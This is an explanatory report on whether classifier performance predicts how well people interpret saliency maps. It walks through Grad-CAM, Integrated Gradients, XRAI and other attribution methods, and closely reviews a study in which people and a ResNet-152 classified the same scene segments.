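# Whether model performance predicts how well people can interpret saliency explanations

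## What saliency maps show and what "model performance" can mean

A saliency map shows how much each region of an image influenced the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes. Researchers usually lay the map over the image, with warm colours on the regions that mattered most. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes these maps as among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers. A typical user is a radiologist who wants to know which part of a scan led a program to report a tumour, or an engineer who suspects that a program has learned the wrong thing.

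Testing whether a map helps these people takes an experiment with participants, which requires time and money. Measuring the classifier's performance requires far less of both, so it would be convenient if that measurement could replace the experiment. Whether it can depends partly on what "performance" means, since researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

### What the classifier does, and what the map adds

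An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "desert". The class with the highest score is its prediction. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Many of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Their layers slide small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of numbers (a feature map, or channel) with high values wherever its pattern occurs. Early layers respond to colours and textures, and later ones to shapes and objects. ResNet-152, which user studies often use, stacks many such layers, adds shortcuts that carry data past some of them, and ends in a layer that turns the features into class scores. Vision transformers, a newer design, cut the image into patches and compute how heavily to weight the other patches when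 processing each one.

A saliency map partly explains why a network labelled a particular photograph "lighthouse". Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, say that it addresses the question "Where does the model look?" They note that a bright spot on a bird's head may mean that the network has learned the concept of a beak, or only that it responds to bright areas. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, also distinguishes where the evidence lies from what the network does with it. If the top of a lighthouse lights up, the network may have used the shape of the lantern, the red paint or the contrast with the sky, and the map looks the same in all three cases.

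The word "look" can also mislead. People see sharply only in a small central area and have to move their eyes, while a standard convolutional network processes the whole image, as Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) stress in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*. A dark region in a saliency map therefore means that the network processed the region but its contents did not contribute to the score.

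A saliency map is also an answer to a particular question about a particular class. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture may be a good answer to one of these questions but irrelevant to why the image shows a dog and not a cat. Most common methods, including the ones below, address only the question about a single class, so a user who has a comparison in mind can misread a map that correctly answers the single-class question.

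### How attribution methods compute a map

An attribution method is a procedure that computes saliency maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most common. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, where the channels carry information about objects and still preserve their positions. It has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the channels $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the score $y^c$ for the class $c$ of interest, before softmax.
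2. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every channel. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the value in that cell rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each channel. The average is the channel's weight.
4. Multiply each channel by its weight, add the channels together, and replace negative results with zero. The function that does the replacing is the ReLU.
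5. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the image.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 are

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

A tiny invented network shows the arithmetic. Suppose its last layer has two channels of 2×2 cells, and the class is "lighthouse". The channels hold the values

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

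Suppose further that the gradients are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 in the first channel, and −0.2, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.2 in the second. The averages give weights of 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum, before and after the ReLU, is

$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.25\\-0.5&-1\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.25\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The finished map is bright in the top left corner, faint in the top right, and blank elsewhere. The bottom right cell has the layer's highest activation, but it is in a channel that counts against "lighthouse", so the ReLU sets it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because negative cells probably belong to other classes. The grid has only 14×14 cells in VGG-16 and AlexNet, the two older networks they used most, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs rather than outlines.

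Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to fix a fault in plain gradients, which they illustrate with the one-input network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat as $x$ goes from 1 to 2. The gradient at $x=2$ is zero, so a method that uses only that gradient would give the input no credit, even though the input alone caused the output to change.

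Their remedy is to start from a baseline image $x'$, usually plain black, to blend it gradually into the real image $x$, and to add up the gradients along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Here $F$ is the network's output for the class and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores of all pixels always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 blended images approximates the integral.

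Pixel scores have two drawbacks for a human viewer. The first is that they form a scatter of dots. The second is that with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero because the factor $x_i-x'_i$ is zero, so a map of a black beetle can leave out the beetle. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) addresses both. It computes Integrated Gradients from a black and from a white baseline, which gives every pixel the same total weight whatever its brightness. It then divides the image into regions of similar colour six times, from fine to coarse, and keeps all the overlapping regions so that the result does not depend on a single division. It also widens each region by five pixels to include the edges.

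The pooling starts from an empty mask $M$. For each region $s$, XRAI computes the average pixel score $A_i$ over the part of the region that the mask does not yet cover:

$$g_s=\frac{1}{\mathrm{area}(s\setminus M)}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M}A_i.$$

The region with the highest average score per pixel joins the mask, and the calculation repeats until the mask fills the image or no regions remain. A region of 100 pixels with a total score of 5 (0.05 per pixel) joins before one of 400 pixels with a total of 8 (0.02 per pixel). The order in which regions join is their ranking by importance. Positive and negative scores inside a region cancel, so a region with strong but opposing pixel scores ranks low. The result often has the outline of a whole object, although the algorithm has no information about what people regard as an object.

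Two further methods need only the network's inputs and outputs. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear formula to these records, counting versions close to the original more heavily. The weight of each patch in the formula is its importance.

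*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers the image with many random masks, one at a time, and records the classifier's score for the class under each one. The map is the average of the masks, each weighted by its score, so a pixel ranks high if the classifier tended to give the class a high score when that pixel was visible.

All of these methods depend on choices that the finished map does not show. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list them: what counts as an absent feature, which baseline is used for comparison, which path leads from the baseline to the image, and which altered images count as similar. Two methods can therefore produce different maps of the same prediction even when both are implemented correctly.

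### Maps made by people, and how a map becomes a segment

A human attention map marks the regions of an image that people looked at or judged relevant.

In eye tracking, a camera records where people fixate while they classify an image. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) turns the recordings into a map by placing a soft-edged spot around each fixation, giving longer fixations more weight, and adding up the spots of all 25 participants. In drawing, people use a mouse to trace a polygon around the area they consider most relevant. Pixels inside the polygon count as 1 and those outside as 0, so gradations appear only when the researchers add up the whole group's drawings.

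Eye tracking does not require people to know what information they use, but people tend to look at the centre of the screen and at faces whatever the task. They also look at places where an object might have been but was not. And because people grasp the gist of a scene at a glance, they may use some information without ever fixating on it. Drawing avoids these distractions but requires people to know what information they use. Asked what makes a scene a desert, one person outlines all the sand and another an arbitrary patch of it, and neither outline necessarily matches what they used. Müller and colleagues therefore add a compromise to their eye-tracking study by asking participants to look deliberately at the areas that matter. The gaze maps in the later scene experiments, in which people and a network classify the same fragments, come from this version.

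To compare such different maps, researchers reduce each one to a segment, which is the top-scoring share of the image. For a 5% segment, they rank all pixels by their value in the map, keep the top 5% visible and paint the rest black. In a 1,024 by 1,024 image, this leaves about 52,000 pixels visible, in one piece or several. The method is the same whether the values come from Grad-CAM, XRAI, eye movements or drawings, so for a given share the viewer always sees the same amount of the image.

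The cut hides how pixels within the segment differ in importance and removes all information about those just below the threshold. Müller and colleagues chose a segment size of 5% partly because larger segments from people and networks can become too similar to tell apart, and partly because large areas in several of their photographs had received no human attention, which left nothing to rank. Some researchers instead hide the top-scoring pixels, reasoning that classification should get worse if those pixels mattered.

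### Fidelity, plausibility and human interpretability

A saliency map can be good in at least three senses. Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is how well the map reflects what the classifier used. Plausibility is how closely it matches the regions people consider relevant. Human interpretability is how well people perform a stated task with it. Their accuracy and speed measure this directly, while their ratings are a less direct measure because people may like an explanation that does not help them.

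A classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately made flawed shows how the three can differ. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, so it labels a husky in a snowy field as a wolf.

A map of this prediction that highlights the snow has high fidelity. Its plausibility is low because people asked to mark the relevant area would mark the dog. Its human interpretability depends on the task. In an image-focused task, people decide what the image shows, and someone who sees only a patch of snow can't tell. In an AI-focused task, people judge or predict what the classifier does, and the same patch tells them what they need to know to predict its output for a wolf on grass. A map that highlights the dog's face would be plausible but unfaithful, and would help people name the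 animal but mislead them about the classifier.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) explain in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that in medicine, too, a map may highlight a lesion even though changing the lesion hardly affects the prediction, while a faithful map may highlight an irrelevant feature of the scan. When a map misses the lesion, the attribution method may be at fault, or the classifier may never have used the lesion. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) separates these possibilities with an additional test on mammograms that involves no saliency map. The test fills in the lesion with surrounding tissue and checks whether the classifier's score drops more than when other regions of the breast are filled in the same way.

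Human markings therefore cannot test whether a saliency map is faithful to the model. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cows by the grass around them. A correct map of that network highlights the grass, so comparing it with an outline of the cow would make it look wrong.

Selvaraju and colleagues observe that a fully faithful explanation would be the complete description of the network, which nobody could read. Perfect fidelity is therefore not a sensible goal for a saliency map, and attribution methods are meant to be accurate only for the image at hand and its close variants.

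### Deletion, insertion and rank correlation

The deletion score measures a map's fidelity without human participants. It starts with the full image, removes pixels in order of importance according to the map, and tracks the probability the classifier assigns to its original prediction. If the map is faithful, the probability falls early. The score is the area under the probability curve, roughly the average probability over all steps, so lower is better. Suppose removing an image one quarter at a time reduces the probability to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 under one map, and to 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 under another. The averages are 0.125 and 0.45, so the first map scores better.

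The insertion score is computed in the opposite direction, by starting from an empty or heavily blurred image and restoring the most important pixels first. A higher score is better because it means the model's probability for the class rises quickly.

Deletion and insertion scores both depend on what replaces a removed pixel, so a deletion score is hard to interpret unless the replacement is reported. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier may label an oval region on a plain grey canvas as a balloon, and the probability then reflects the region's shape as well as its contents. They therefore start insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred area from its surroundings. Poolpol and colleagues compare black, white and the darkest value in the image as replacements, along with a procedure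 for vision transformers that removes a patch from the computation.

Rank correlation expresses how far two orderings agree. Spearman's ρ, the usual version, is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of items and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$. The short formula holds when there are no ties; with ties, ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient of the ranks. It runs from −1 for reversed orders, through 0 for no relationship, to 1 for identical ones.

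Researchers use Spearman's ρ to compare two maps of the same image, with the pixels or cells as items, or to compare two rankings of attribution methods, for example one by how well people work with the maps and one by deletion score. Rankings of methods often have a small $n$. With four methods, a single swap of neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8, and two random orders agree perfectly one time in 24, so a high ρ over a handful of methods is weak evidence. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of the differences. It would be the same whether people did slightly better with the top method than with the bottom one or twice as well.

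### Three meanings of "model performance"

**Segment accuracy** is how often a classifier is right when it sees only a segment of each image, with the rest masked. It is similar to insertion measured at a single point on the curve, except that it counts correct classifications, while insertion tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the network misclassified the full photograph, a faithful segment may well reproduce the error, so a good map can lower segment accuracy. Another complication is that the masked images are mostly black, unlike anything the network saw in training.

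Segment accuracy can predict human interpretability only if the segments that are enough for the network to classify an image are also enough for people to name its content. This has to hold across attribution methods applied to the same images, so if the network does better with Grad-CAM than with XRAI, people must too. If both only did better on lighthouses than on dining rooms, the photographs rather than the maps could be the reason. A general rule would also have to cover segments that come from human gaze and drawings. Even such a rule would apply only to naming the content of an image, because segment accuracy contains no information about whether people can foresee the classifier's mistakes.

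**Benchmark accuracy** is how often a classifier is right on ordinary, fully visible test images. It has the same value for every map computed from a given classifier, so it cannot distinguish a good attribution method from a bad one. For accuracy to predict how well people can interpret saliency maps, people would have to perform better with maps from more accurate classifiers when the attribution method, images and task are held constant.

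The argument for expecting this assumes that a more accurate network relies on the objects themselves, that its map highlights those objects, and that people can make sense of the map. The wolf classifier violates the first assumption, yet it could score perfectly on a test set in which every wolf stands in snow. Studies of the other assumptions also differ in what they measure. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compares the accuracy of 11 networks with the overlap between their maps and regions marked by annotators. The paper states that this overlap does not measure human usefulness. This report calls the overlap plausibility, and inferring human interpretability from it still requires evidence from people.

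**Prediction correctness** is whether the classifier was right about the image that the map explains, so it can vary between images within the same network. To predict human interpretability, it would have to distinguish cases where a map helps people from cases where it does not. Testing this requires comparing people who see a map with people who do not, separately for right and wrong predictions. Without the group that sees no map, a map can seem to help participants who simply accept every label, because they will be correct whenever the classifier is.

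The direction of the effect may also depend on the task, so Müller sorts the user studies by task (image-focused or AI-focused) and by whether the prediction was correct. In practice, a radiologist with a new scan cannot use prediction correctness to decide whether to trust the map, because the radiologist, unlike a researcher running an experiment, does not know the right answer.

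## People and a network classify the same fragments of scenes

Previous studies disagreed about whether maps made by people are more useful to other people or to networks, and they were hard to reconcile because each used different photographs, maps and tasks. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (preprint 2023, journal publication March 2024), Müller and colleagues gave people and a network the same 240 scene segments to classify, to test directly whether the network's accuracy matches human performance. All the network results come from one ResNet-152.

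### The photographs and the task

The photographs come from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million images in 365 classes of place. Müller and colleagues chose 60 of them, covering three types of scene with two similar classes each. The ten lighthouses and ten windmills are "objects", because a single thing in the picture determines the class. Offices and dining rooms are indoor scenes. All of these photographs contain tables and chairs, so people have to tell the rooms apart by the combination of things in them. Deserts and wheat fields are landscapes, where the class depends on the overall look of the scene.

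The researchers took four 5% segments from each photograph, one each based on gaze, drawing, Grad-CAM and XRAI. The gaze and drawing data came from the earlier eye-tracking study, whose participants did not take part in the new experiments. The Grad-CAM and XRAI maps came from a ResNet-152 that the researchers had trained on Places365. Müller and colleagues reported in the earlier study that the correct class was among this network's five highest-scoring classes for 85% of whole images. In that study, they computed every Grad-CAM map for the correct class, whatever the network's answer. For example, if the network classified a lighthouse as an oil rig, the map still highlighted the evidence for "lighthouse". The Grad-CAM segments therefore do not always show the evidence behind the network's own answer.

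In each trial, a participant read one of the six class names for one second and then saw a segment surrounded by black. They pressed one key if the segment matched the name and another if not. The name was correct in half of the trials, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Each participant completed four blocks of 60 segments, one block for each kind of map. Each experiment had 24 participants because four blocks can be ordered in 24 ways. Participants knew that the experiment was about explaining AI, but not that half of the segments came from people.

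### What people recognised

In Experiment 1, the wrong names came at random from the other five classes. Participants made errors on 6.0% of gaze segments, 7.1% of drawing segments, 9.5% of Grad-CAM segments and 13.2% of XRAI segments.

A flaw in this design let participants answer by exclusion. Someone who reads "desert" and then sees a dark square can press "no" without recognising the square as a computer monitor. Müller and colleagues analysed the trials with wrong names separately and found that participants were nearly always right, whatever the map or image type. Half of the trials therefore provided almost no information about the quality of the segments.

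Experiment 2 closed this loophole by always using the other class of the same type as the wrong name, so a desert segment could follow "wheat field" but not "office". It had 24 new participants and was otherwise the same. The table gives the error rates from both experiments, the response times from Experiment 2, and the ratings from a third experiment.

| Image type | Map | Errors, Exp. 1 | Errors, Exp. 2 | Response time, Exp. 2 | Rating (1–10), Exp. 3 |
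|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Gaze | 3.1% | 4.0% | 900 ms | 9.4 |
| | Drawing | 4.2% | 4.2% | 828 ms | 9.7 |
| | Grad-CAM | 11.9% | 15.0% | 1,059 ms | 6.7 |
| | XRAI | 9.2% | 7.5% | 947 ms | 8.6 |
| Indoor scenes | Gaze | 4.9% | 6.2% | 1,026 ms | 7.0 |
| | Drawing | 4.9% | 9.0% | 995 ms | 6.8 |
| | Grad-CAM | 5.4% | 6.0% | 976 ms | 7.2 |
| | XRAI | 12.5% | 16.2% | 1,292 ms | 4.5 |
| Landscapes | Gaze | 10.0% | 12.9% | 1,014 ms | 7.2 |
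| | Drawing | 12.1% | 10.4% | 947 ms | 7.0 |
| | Grad-CAM | 11.3% | 15.0% | 1,002 ms | 7.0 |
| | XRAI | 17.9% | 19.4% | 1,088 ms | 5.7 |

Which of the two machine methods led to fewer errors depended on the type of photograph. In Experiment 2, people made twice as many errors with Grad-CAM as with XRAI on objects (15.0% against 7.5%), but far fewer on indoor scenes (6.0% against 16.2%), where Grad-CAM was as good as gaze and drawing. The averages over all the photographs, 12.0% and 14.4%, hide this effect because they did not differ significantly.

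The results for landscapes were less clear. In Experiment 2, XRAI was worse than gaze and drawing, but Grad-CAM did not differ reliably from any other map, including XRAI. In Experiment 1, Grad-CAM had been significantly better than XRAI on the same segments.

The segments suggest why the methods failed where they did. Grad-CAM often highlighted the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and some of its surroundings, but left out the more distinctive top. XRAI, which builds its maps from regions of similar colour, tended to select things with clear edges. In the indoor scenes these were chair seats, table legs, windows and monitors, many of which could belong to either room. Grad-CAM more often selected the dishes on a dining table. In wheat fields, XRAI sometimes selected a tree.

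These explanations also show how much the result depends on the choice of classes. Lighthouses and windmills are both tall structures that are most distinctive at the top, so a method that places its highlight too low fails on both. Müller and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM might have done better on objects whose parts are all equally informative, and that XRAI might have done better on rooms that can be recognized from a single object, such as a kitchen with a stove. XRAI's small disadvantage on objects came from only two images, whereas Grad-CAM's disadvantage appeared fairly consistently across the lighthouses and windmills.

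### What people thought of the segments

For Experiment 3, seven participants from Experiment 1 and 25 from Experiment 2 rated how well each segment depicted its class. All 32 saw the full set of 240 segments again in random order, each next to its correct class name. Leaving out the seven from Experiment 1 did not change the overall pattern.

The ratings largely followed the error rates. Grad-CAM received its lowest rating on objects, and XRAI scored lowest of the four maps on indoor scenes and landscapes. The ratings also distinguished the maps more clearly than the error rates did. People rated XRAI segments of objects reliably lower than gaze segments (8.6 versus 9.4), although error rates for the two did not differ significantly in Experiment 2.

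In this study, people's ratings would have produced nearly the same ranking as their measured performance. However, the conditions were favourable, because the raters had just spent 20 to 30 minutes using the segments and could see the correct answer while they judged. Ratings from people who have never tried to use a map are weaker evidence.

### What the network recognised

Müller and colleagues ran the same blacked-out images through the ResNet-152 that had produced the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps. They recorded true class certainty, which is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. They also recorded top-5 accuracy, which is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five most probable classes. Each figure in the next table is an average over 20 images.

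| Map | Objects: certainty | Objects: top-5 | Indoor scenes: certainty | Indoor scenes: top-5 | Landscapes: certainty | Landscapes: top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | .047 | .35 | .000 | .00 | .007 | .05 |
| Drawing | .238 | .80 | .001 | .00 | .012 | .15 |
| Grad-CAM | .046 | .30 | .001 | .00 | .013 | .15 |
| XRAI | .161 | .50 | .002 | .00 | .008 | .00 |

The network did best with the drawings, although the researchers had expected it to do best with its own maps. On objects, its top five classes included the correct one for 16 of the 20 drawing segments, compared with 10 for XRAI, 7 for gaze and 6 for Grad-CAM.

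The network failed on every indoor segment. With each of the four maps, it gave the correct class an average probability below 0.0027, the probability each class would get if all 365 were treated as equally likely. Five classes picked at random would include the correct one 1.4% of the time. The indoor figures are therefore no better than guessing, and the small differences between them can't be used to compare the maps.

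Accuracy was only slightly better for landscapes. Grad-CAM's top-5 accuracy of .15 corresponds to three photographs, and XRAI's was zero, so the two methods differ by three photographs. Müller and colleagues give averages and standard deviations for the network but no significance tests. The standard deviations are large. For XRAI on objects, the average certainty is .161 with a standard deviation of .228, because the network's certainty was high for some segments and close to zero for others.

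Of the two machine methods, XRAI was easier than Grad-CAM for both people and the network on objects, and harder for both on landscapes. The study's abstract accordingly reports that people and the model "largely agreed" on the attribution methods. But two methods can come in only two orders, so chance alone would produce agreement on both image types one time in four. No comparison was possible on the indoor scenes, where people's error rates with the two methods differed most.

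People and the network clearly differed on the human-made maps. In Experiment 2, people's error rates on objects were almost the same for gaze (4.0%) and drawing (4.2%). The network had 16 objects in its top five with drawing, but only 7 with gaze. Someone choosing between the two maps by segment accuracy would have wrongly concluded that people find gaze segments much harder to interpret.

### Larger segments change the order

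Because the network did so poorly at 5%, Müller and colleagues enlarged the segments in steps of five percentage points, up to half of the image. The machine methods rank every pixel, so all 20 photographs of each type stayed in the comparison. The human maps often covered too little of the image to fill the larger segments. Of the 20 object images, only five had enough gaze to fill a 10% segment, and none had enough for 20%. For drawing, the number of usable object images fell from 20 to 12 at 10% and to none at 30%. The lines for human maps on objects are therefore based on different sets of photographs at different segment sizes.

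The network improved steadily on indoor scenes and landscapes as the segments grew, except with gaze segments. On indoor scenes it improved most with XRAI, which overtook all other maps when segments covered about 25% of the image and reached a top-5 accuracy of .9 with segments larger than 30%. Grad-CAM segments were harder for the network than XRAI segments throughout. People showed the opposite pattern with small segments, doing far worse on indoor scenes with XRAI than with any other map.

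People saw only 5% segments, so it is unknown whether their order would also reverse with larger ones. It might, because a larger XRAI segment could include the desk along with the monitor, which would make an office much easier to recognise. Researchers could test this despite the shortage of human gaze data, since larger Grad-CAM and XRAI segments were available for every photograph. Until someone does, how the network's result on indoor scenes compares with the human one depends on the size at which researchers measure segment accuracy, because the network has no usable result at 5% and contradicts the human result at 30%.

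The network classified objects less accurately as the segments grew. With drawing and XRAI, it did better on a small piece of a lighthouse than on a larger piece that included the surrounding sky and coast. Müller and colleagues infer that areas outside the object tend to reduce the network's accuracy. The loss of photographs may account for part of the decline with drawings, but not for the decline with XRAI.

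### Ranking the maps for people and for the network

Spearman's ρ can measure how closely the human and network results agree. For each image type, one ranking orders the four maps from fewest to most human errors in Experiment 2, and the other orders them from highest to lowest network certainty in the true class. The $d^2$ columns show the squared differences between the two ranks.

| Map | Objects: people | Objects: network | $d^2$ | Landscapes: people | Landscapes: network | $d^2$ |
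|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Drawing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| XRAI | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 6 | | | 10 |

With $n=4$, the results are

$$\rho_{\text{objects}}=1-\frac{6\cdot 6}{4\cdot 15}=0.4,\qquad \rho_{\text{landscapes}}=1-\frac{6\cdot 10}{4\cdot 15}=0.$$

People's results agree somewhat with the network's on objects, mostly because both did worst with Grad-CAM, but not on landscapes. A measure of agreement for indoor scenes would be meaningless because the network was guessing.

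These numbers illustrate the method but should not count as findings, because small changes in the data or the measure can change them substantially. On objects, the network's certainty was .047 for gaze and .046 for Grad-CAM. If these values were swapped, ρ would be −0.2 instead of 0.4. On landscapes, replacing certainty with top-5 accuracy, with tied ranks for drawing and Grad-CAM, raises ρ from 0 to 0.63, even though both measures come from the same network outputs.

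Müller and colleagues chose not to correlate human and network results across the photographs because of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship appears in pooled data although it is weaker or absent in every group. In their averages, ρ is 0.4 for objects and 0 for landscapes, but it rises to 0.66 when all eight object and landscape conditions are ranked together. It rises only because both people and the network generally did better on objects than on landscapes.

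### Why gaze segments were hard for the network

The researchers attribute the difference between gaze and drawing to fragmented gaze segments. Fixations spread across an image, so the top 5% of a gaze map can consist of several separate blobs with sharp edges. The researchers argue that people can ignore the gaps between blobs as long as the relevant content is visible, whereas the network is sensitive to them.

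A later paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Herzog and Schrimpf, 2025), reports an experiment in which 50 people and more than 1,000 models tried to recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. People were accurate even when few fragments were present, while most models performed barely above chance. Only models trained on about 5 billion examples began to approach human performance, whereas the ResNet-152 in the scene study had trained on 1.8 million images. The experiment supports the assumption behind the explanation but does not test the explanation itself, because it used fragments of outlines rather than patches of photographs.

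The scene results fit this explanation less well. When Müller and colleagues compared the maps in the earlier study, gaze and drawing seemed to differ in shape and spread only on indoor scenes and landscapes. But the network's large gap between gaze and drawing is on objects, where the shapes were most alike. Grad-CAM's design also favours connected regions, yet on objects the network did as badly with Grad-CAM as with gaze, so evidently the network can do badly even when a segment is not in pieces.

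Differences in content between the gaze and drawing segments may matter more than the researchers assume. The overlap was highest for objects, at .60, so even there two-fifths of each segment showed something different, though the researchers describe the contents as similar. Participants who drew kept closely to the lighthouse or windmill, while gaze also landed on boats and other conspicuous things nearby. The network did worse when larger segments included more of the surroundings, so the extra boats could have lowered its performance too.

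The outline of a segment may also help the network classify it, though the study does not discuss this. Some participants traced the object's contour so carefully that they followed individual windmill blades, and XRAI regions also tend to follow edges. Against a black background, such a segment may have the silhouette of a lighthouse or windmill, so its shape could reveal the class even if its contents did not. Gaze and Grad-CAM produce rounder spots. This would explain why the network did best on objects with drawn segments, followed by XRAI, then gaze and Grad-CAM close together, and why its performance fell as larger segments blurred the silhouette. This conjecture could be tested by filling each segment with plain grey and checking whether the network still identifies the class.

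Müller and colleagues propose two tests of their explanation, neither of which they ran in the study. The first would take a method that scores single pixels, such as Integrated Gradients, and draw its map like the gaze maps, with a soft spot around each important pixel. If fragmentation is the cause, these segments should also become hard for the network to classify, even though they show what the network used. The second would replace the sharp-edged gaze segments with gradual ones, in which brightness fades as attention decreases. The network's difficulty should then disappear.

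### The network had a much harder task

In Experiment 2, participants effectively chose between two classes and knew one of them before the segment appeared, while the network had to pick the correct class from 365 with no hint. The network's result of zero on indoor scenes is therefore not directly comparable with the participants' 6% error rate with Grad-CAM.

Suppose the network is given part of an office scene and assigns "office" a probability of 0.001, "dining room" 0.0002, and a dozen other classes more than either. Its top-5 score for this image is zero, but it would be right if the only options were office and dining room. Müller and colleagues report only certainty and top-5 accuracy over all 365 classes, but they have made the images and code public, so researchers could also score the network by comparing only the two probabilities.

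The yes-or-no format also makes differences between maps look smaller for people. If participants either recognise a segment or guess, they get half of the unrecognised segments right. An error rate of 15.0% then corresponds to recognising 70% of segments, and one of 7.5% to recognising 85%. This model is simplified, since people can also have a vague impression that influences their answer, but it shows why the gap between 4% human errors and 35% network accuracy on gaze segments of objects does not measure how much better people are.

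In *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a benchmark for recognising structure under competing visual content, people chose one of ten answers for each image and were right about 70% of the time. According to the paper, a model's accuracy when choosing among 100 or 1,000 classes does not estimate its accuracy on this ten-answer task.

The mismatch matters less for comparisons between maps. A harder task lowers the network's score for all four maps, but their order can still be informative if the scores stay above chance. The scores are above chance for objects, barely above it for landscapes, and not above it for indoor scenes, so the large gap between gaze and drawing on objects is the most reliable of the network results. Even for objects, the order might change if the network only had to distinguish lighthouses from windmills.

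The participants saw the photographs at a higher resolution than the network did, 1,024 by 1,024 pixels rather than 224 by 224. A 5% segment therefore gave the network only about 2,500 pixels, roughly a twentieth of what people saw, which matters for small details such as dishes on a table. Participants also saw four segments of every photograph, so earlier segments could help them recognize later ones. Changing the order of the blocks balanced this advantage across the maps on average. The advantage may still have differed between image types, because the four segments of a lighthouse often looked almost the same, unlike those of an office.

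### Black masks and a single network

The black area is itself an input to the network. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured its effect in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* by blacking out small square patches of photographs shown to a ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. With half of the image missing, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified a flatworm with random patches missing as a crossword puzzle, presumably because the black squares looked like one. Once a quarter of an image was black, the predictions had little to do with what was still visible, and the segments in the scene study left 95% of the image black.

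The effect can also hide differences between good and bad maps. When Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that LIME maps marked as most important, the ResNet-50 changed its predictions about as often as when they blacked out regions selected by a random map, because the black patches themselves greatly disrupted the network.

This cannot fully explain the scene study's results, since the network named 16 of 20 objects in its top five from drawing segments. One bright region on a black background may disrupt a network less than a pattern of black patches. But the mask's shape differs among the four kinds of map, so segment accuracy depends on both what the segment shows and how the network reacts to the mask's shape. People know that the black area is only a cover. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet retrained on images with missing patches became much less sensitive to them,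 but Müller and colleagues used a network with standard training.

The same network produced the machine-made maps and classified the segments, but the people who classified the human-made segments had not produced them. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot say whether people and networks in general benefit from the same parts of an image. They needed this arrangement to test whether segments that help the explained network also help people. A different network might rank the four maps differently, and the study used only one.

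No condition in the main experiments showed people the whole photograph, with or without a map. People recognise ordinary scenes almost instantly, so they would have made fewer errors with the whole photograph than with any segment. The error rates are a way to compare the information in four kinds of segment, but they do not measure whether a saliency map helps anyone. Measuring that requires experiments of the kind Müller later reviewed. For this reason, Müller and colleagues describe their work as basic research.

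### Newer networks

Nobody appears to have repeated the scene study with a newer network. Using a vision transformer would remove one of the study's main weaknesses, because researchers can leave the hidden patches out of the computation instead of painting them black. Jain and colleagues left patches out in this way with a small vision transformer in 2022. The network mostly kept its original prediction even when large parts of the image were missing, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends vision transformers for attribution studies for the same reason.

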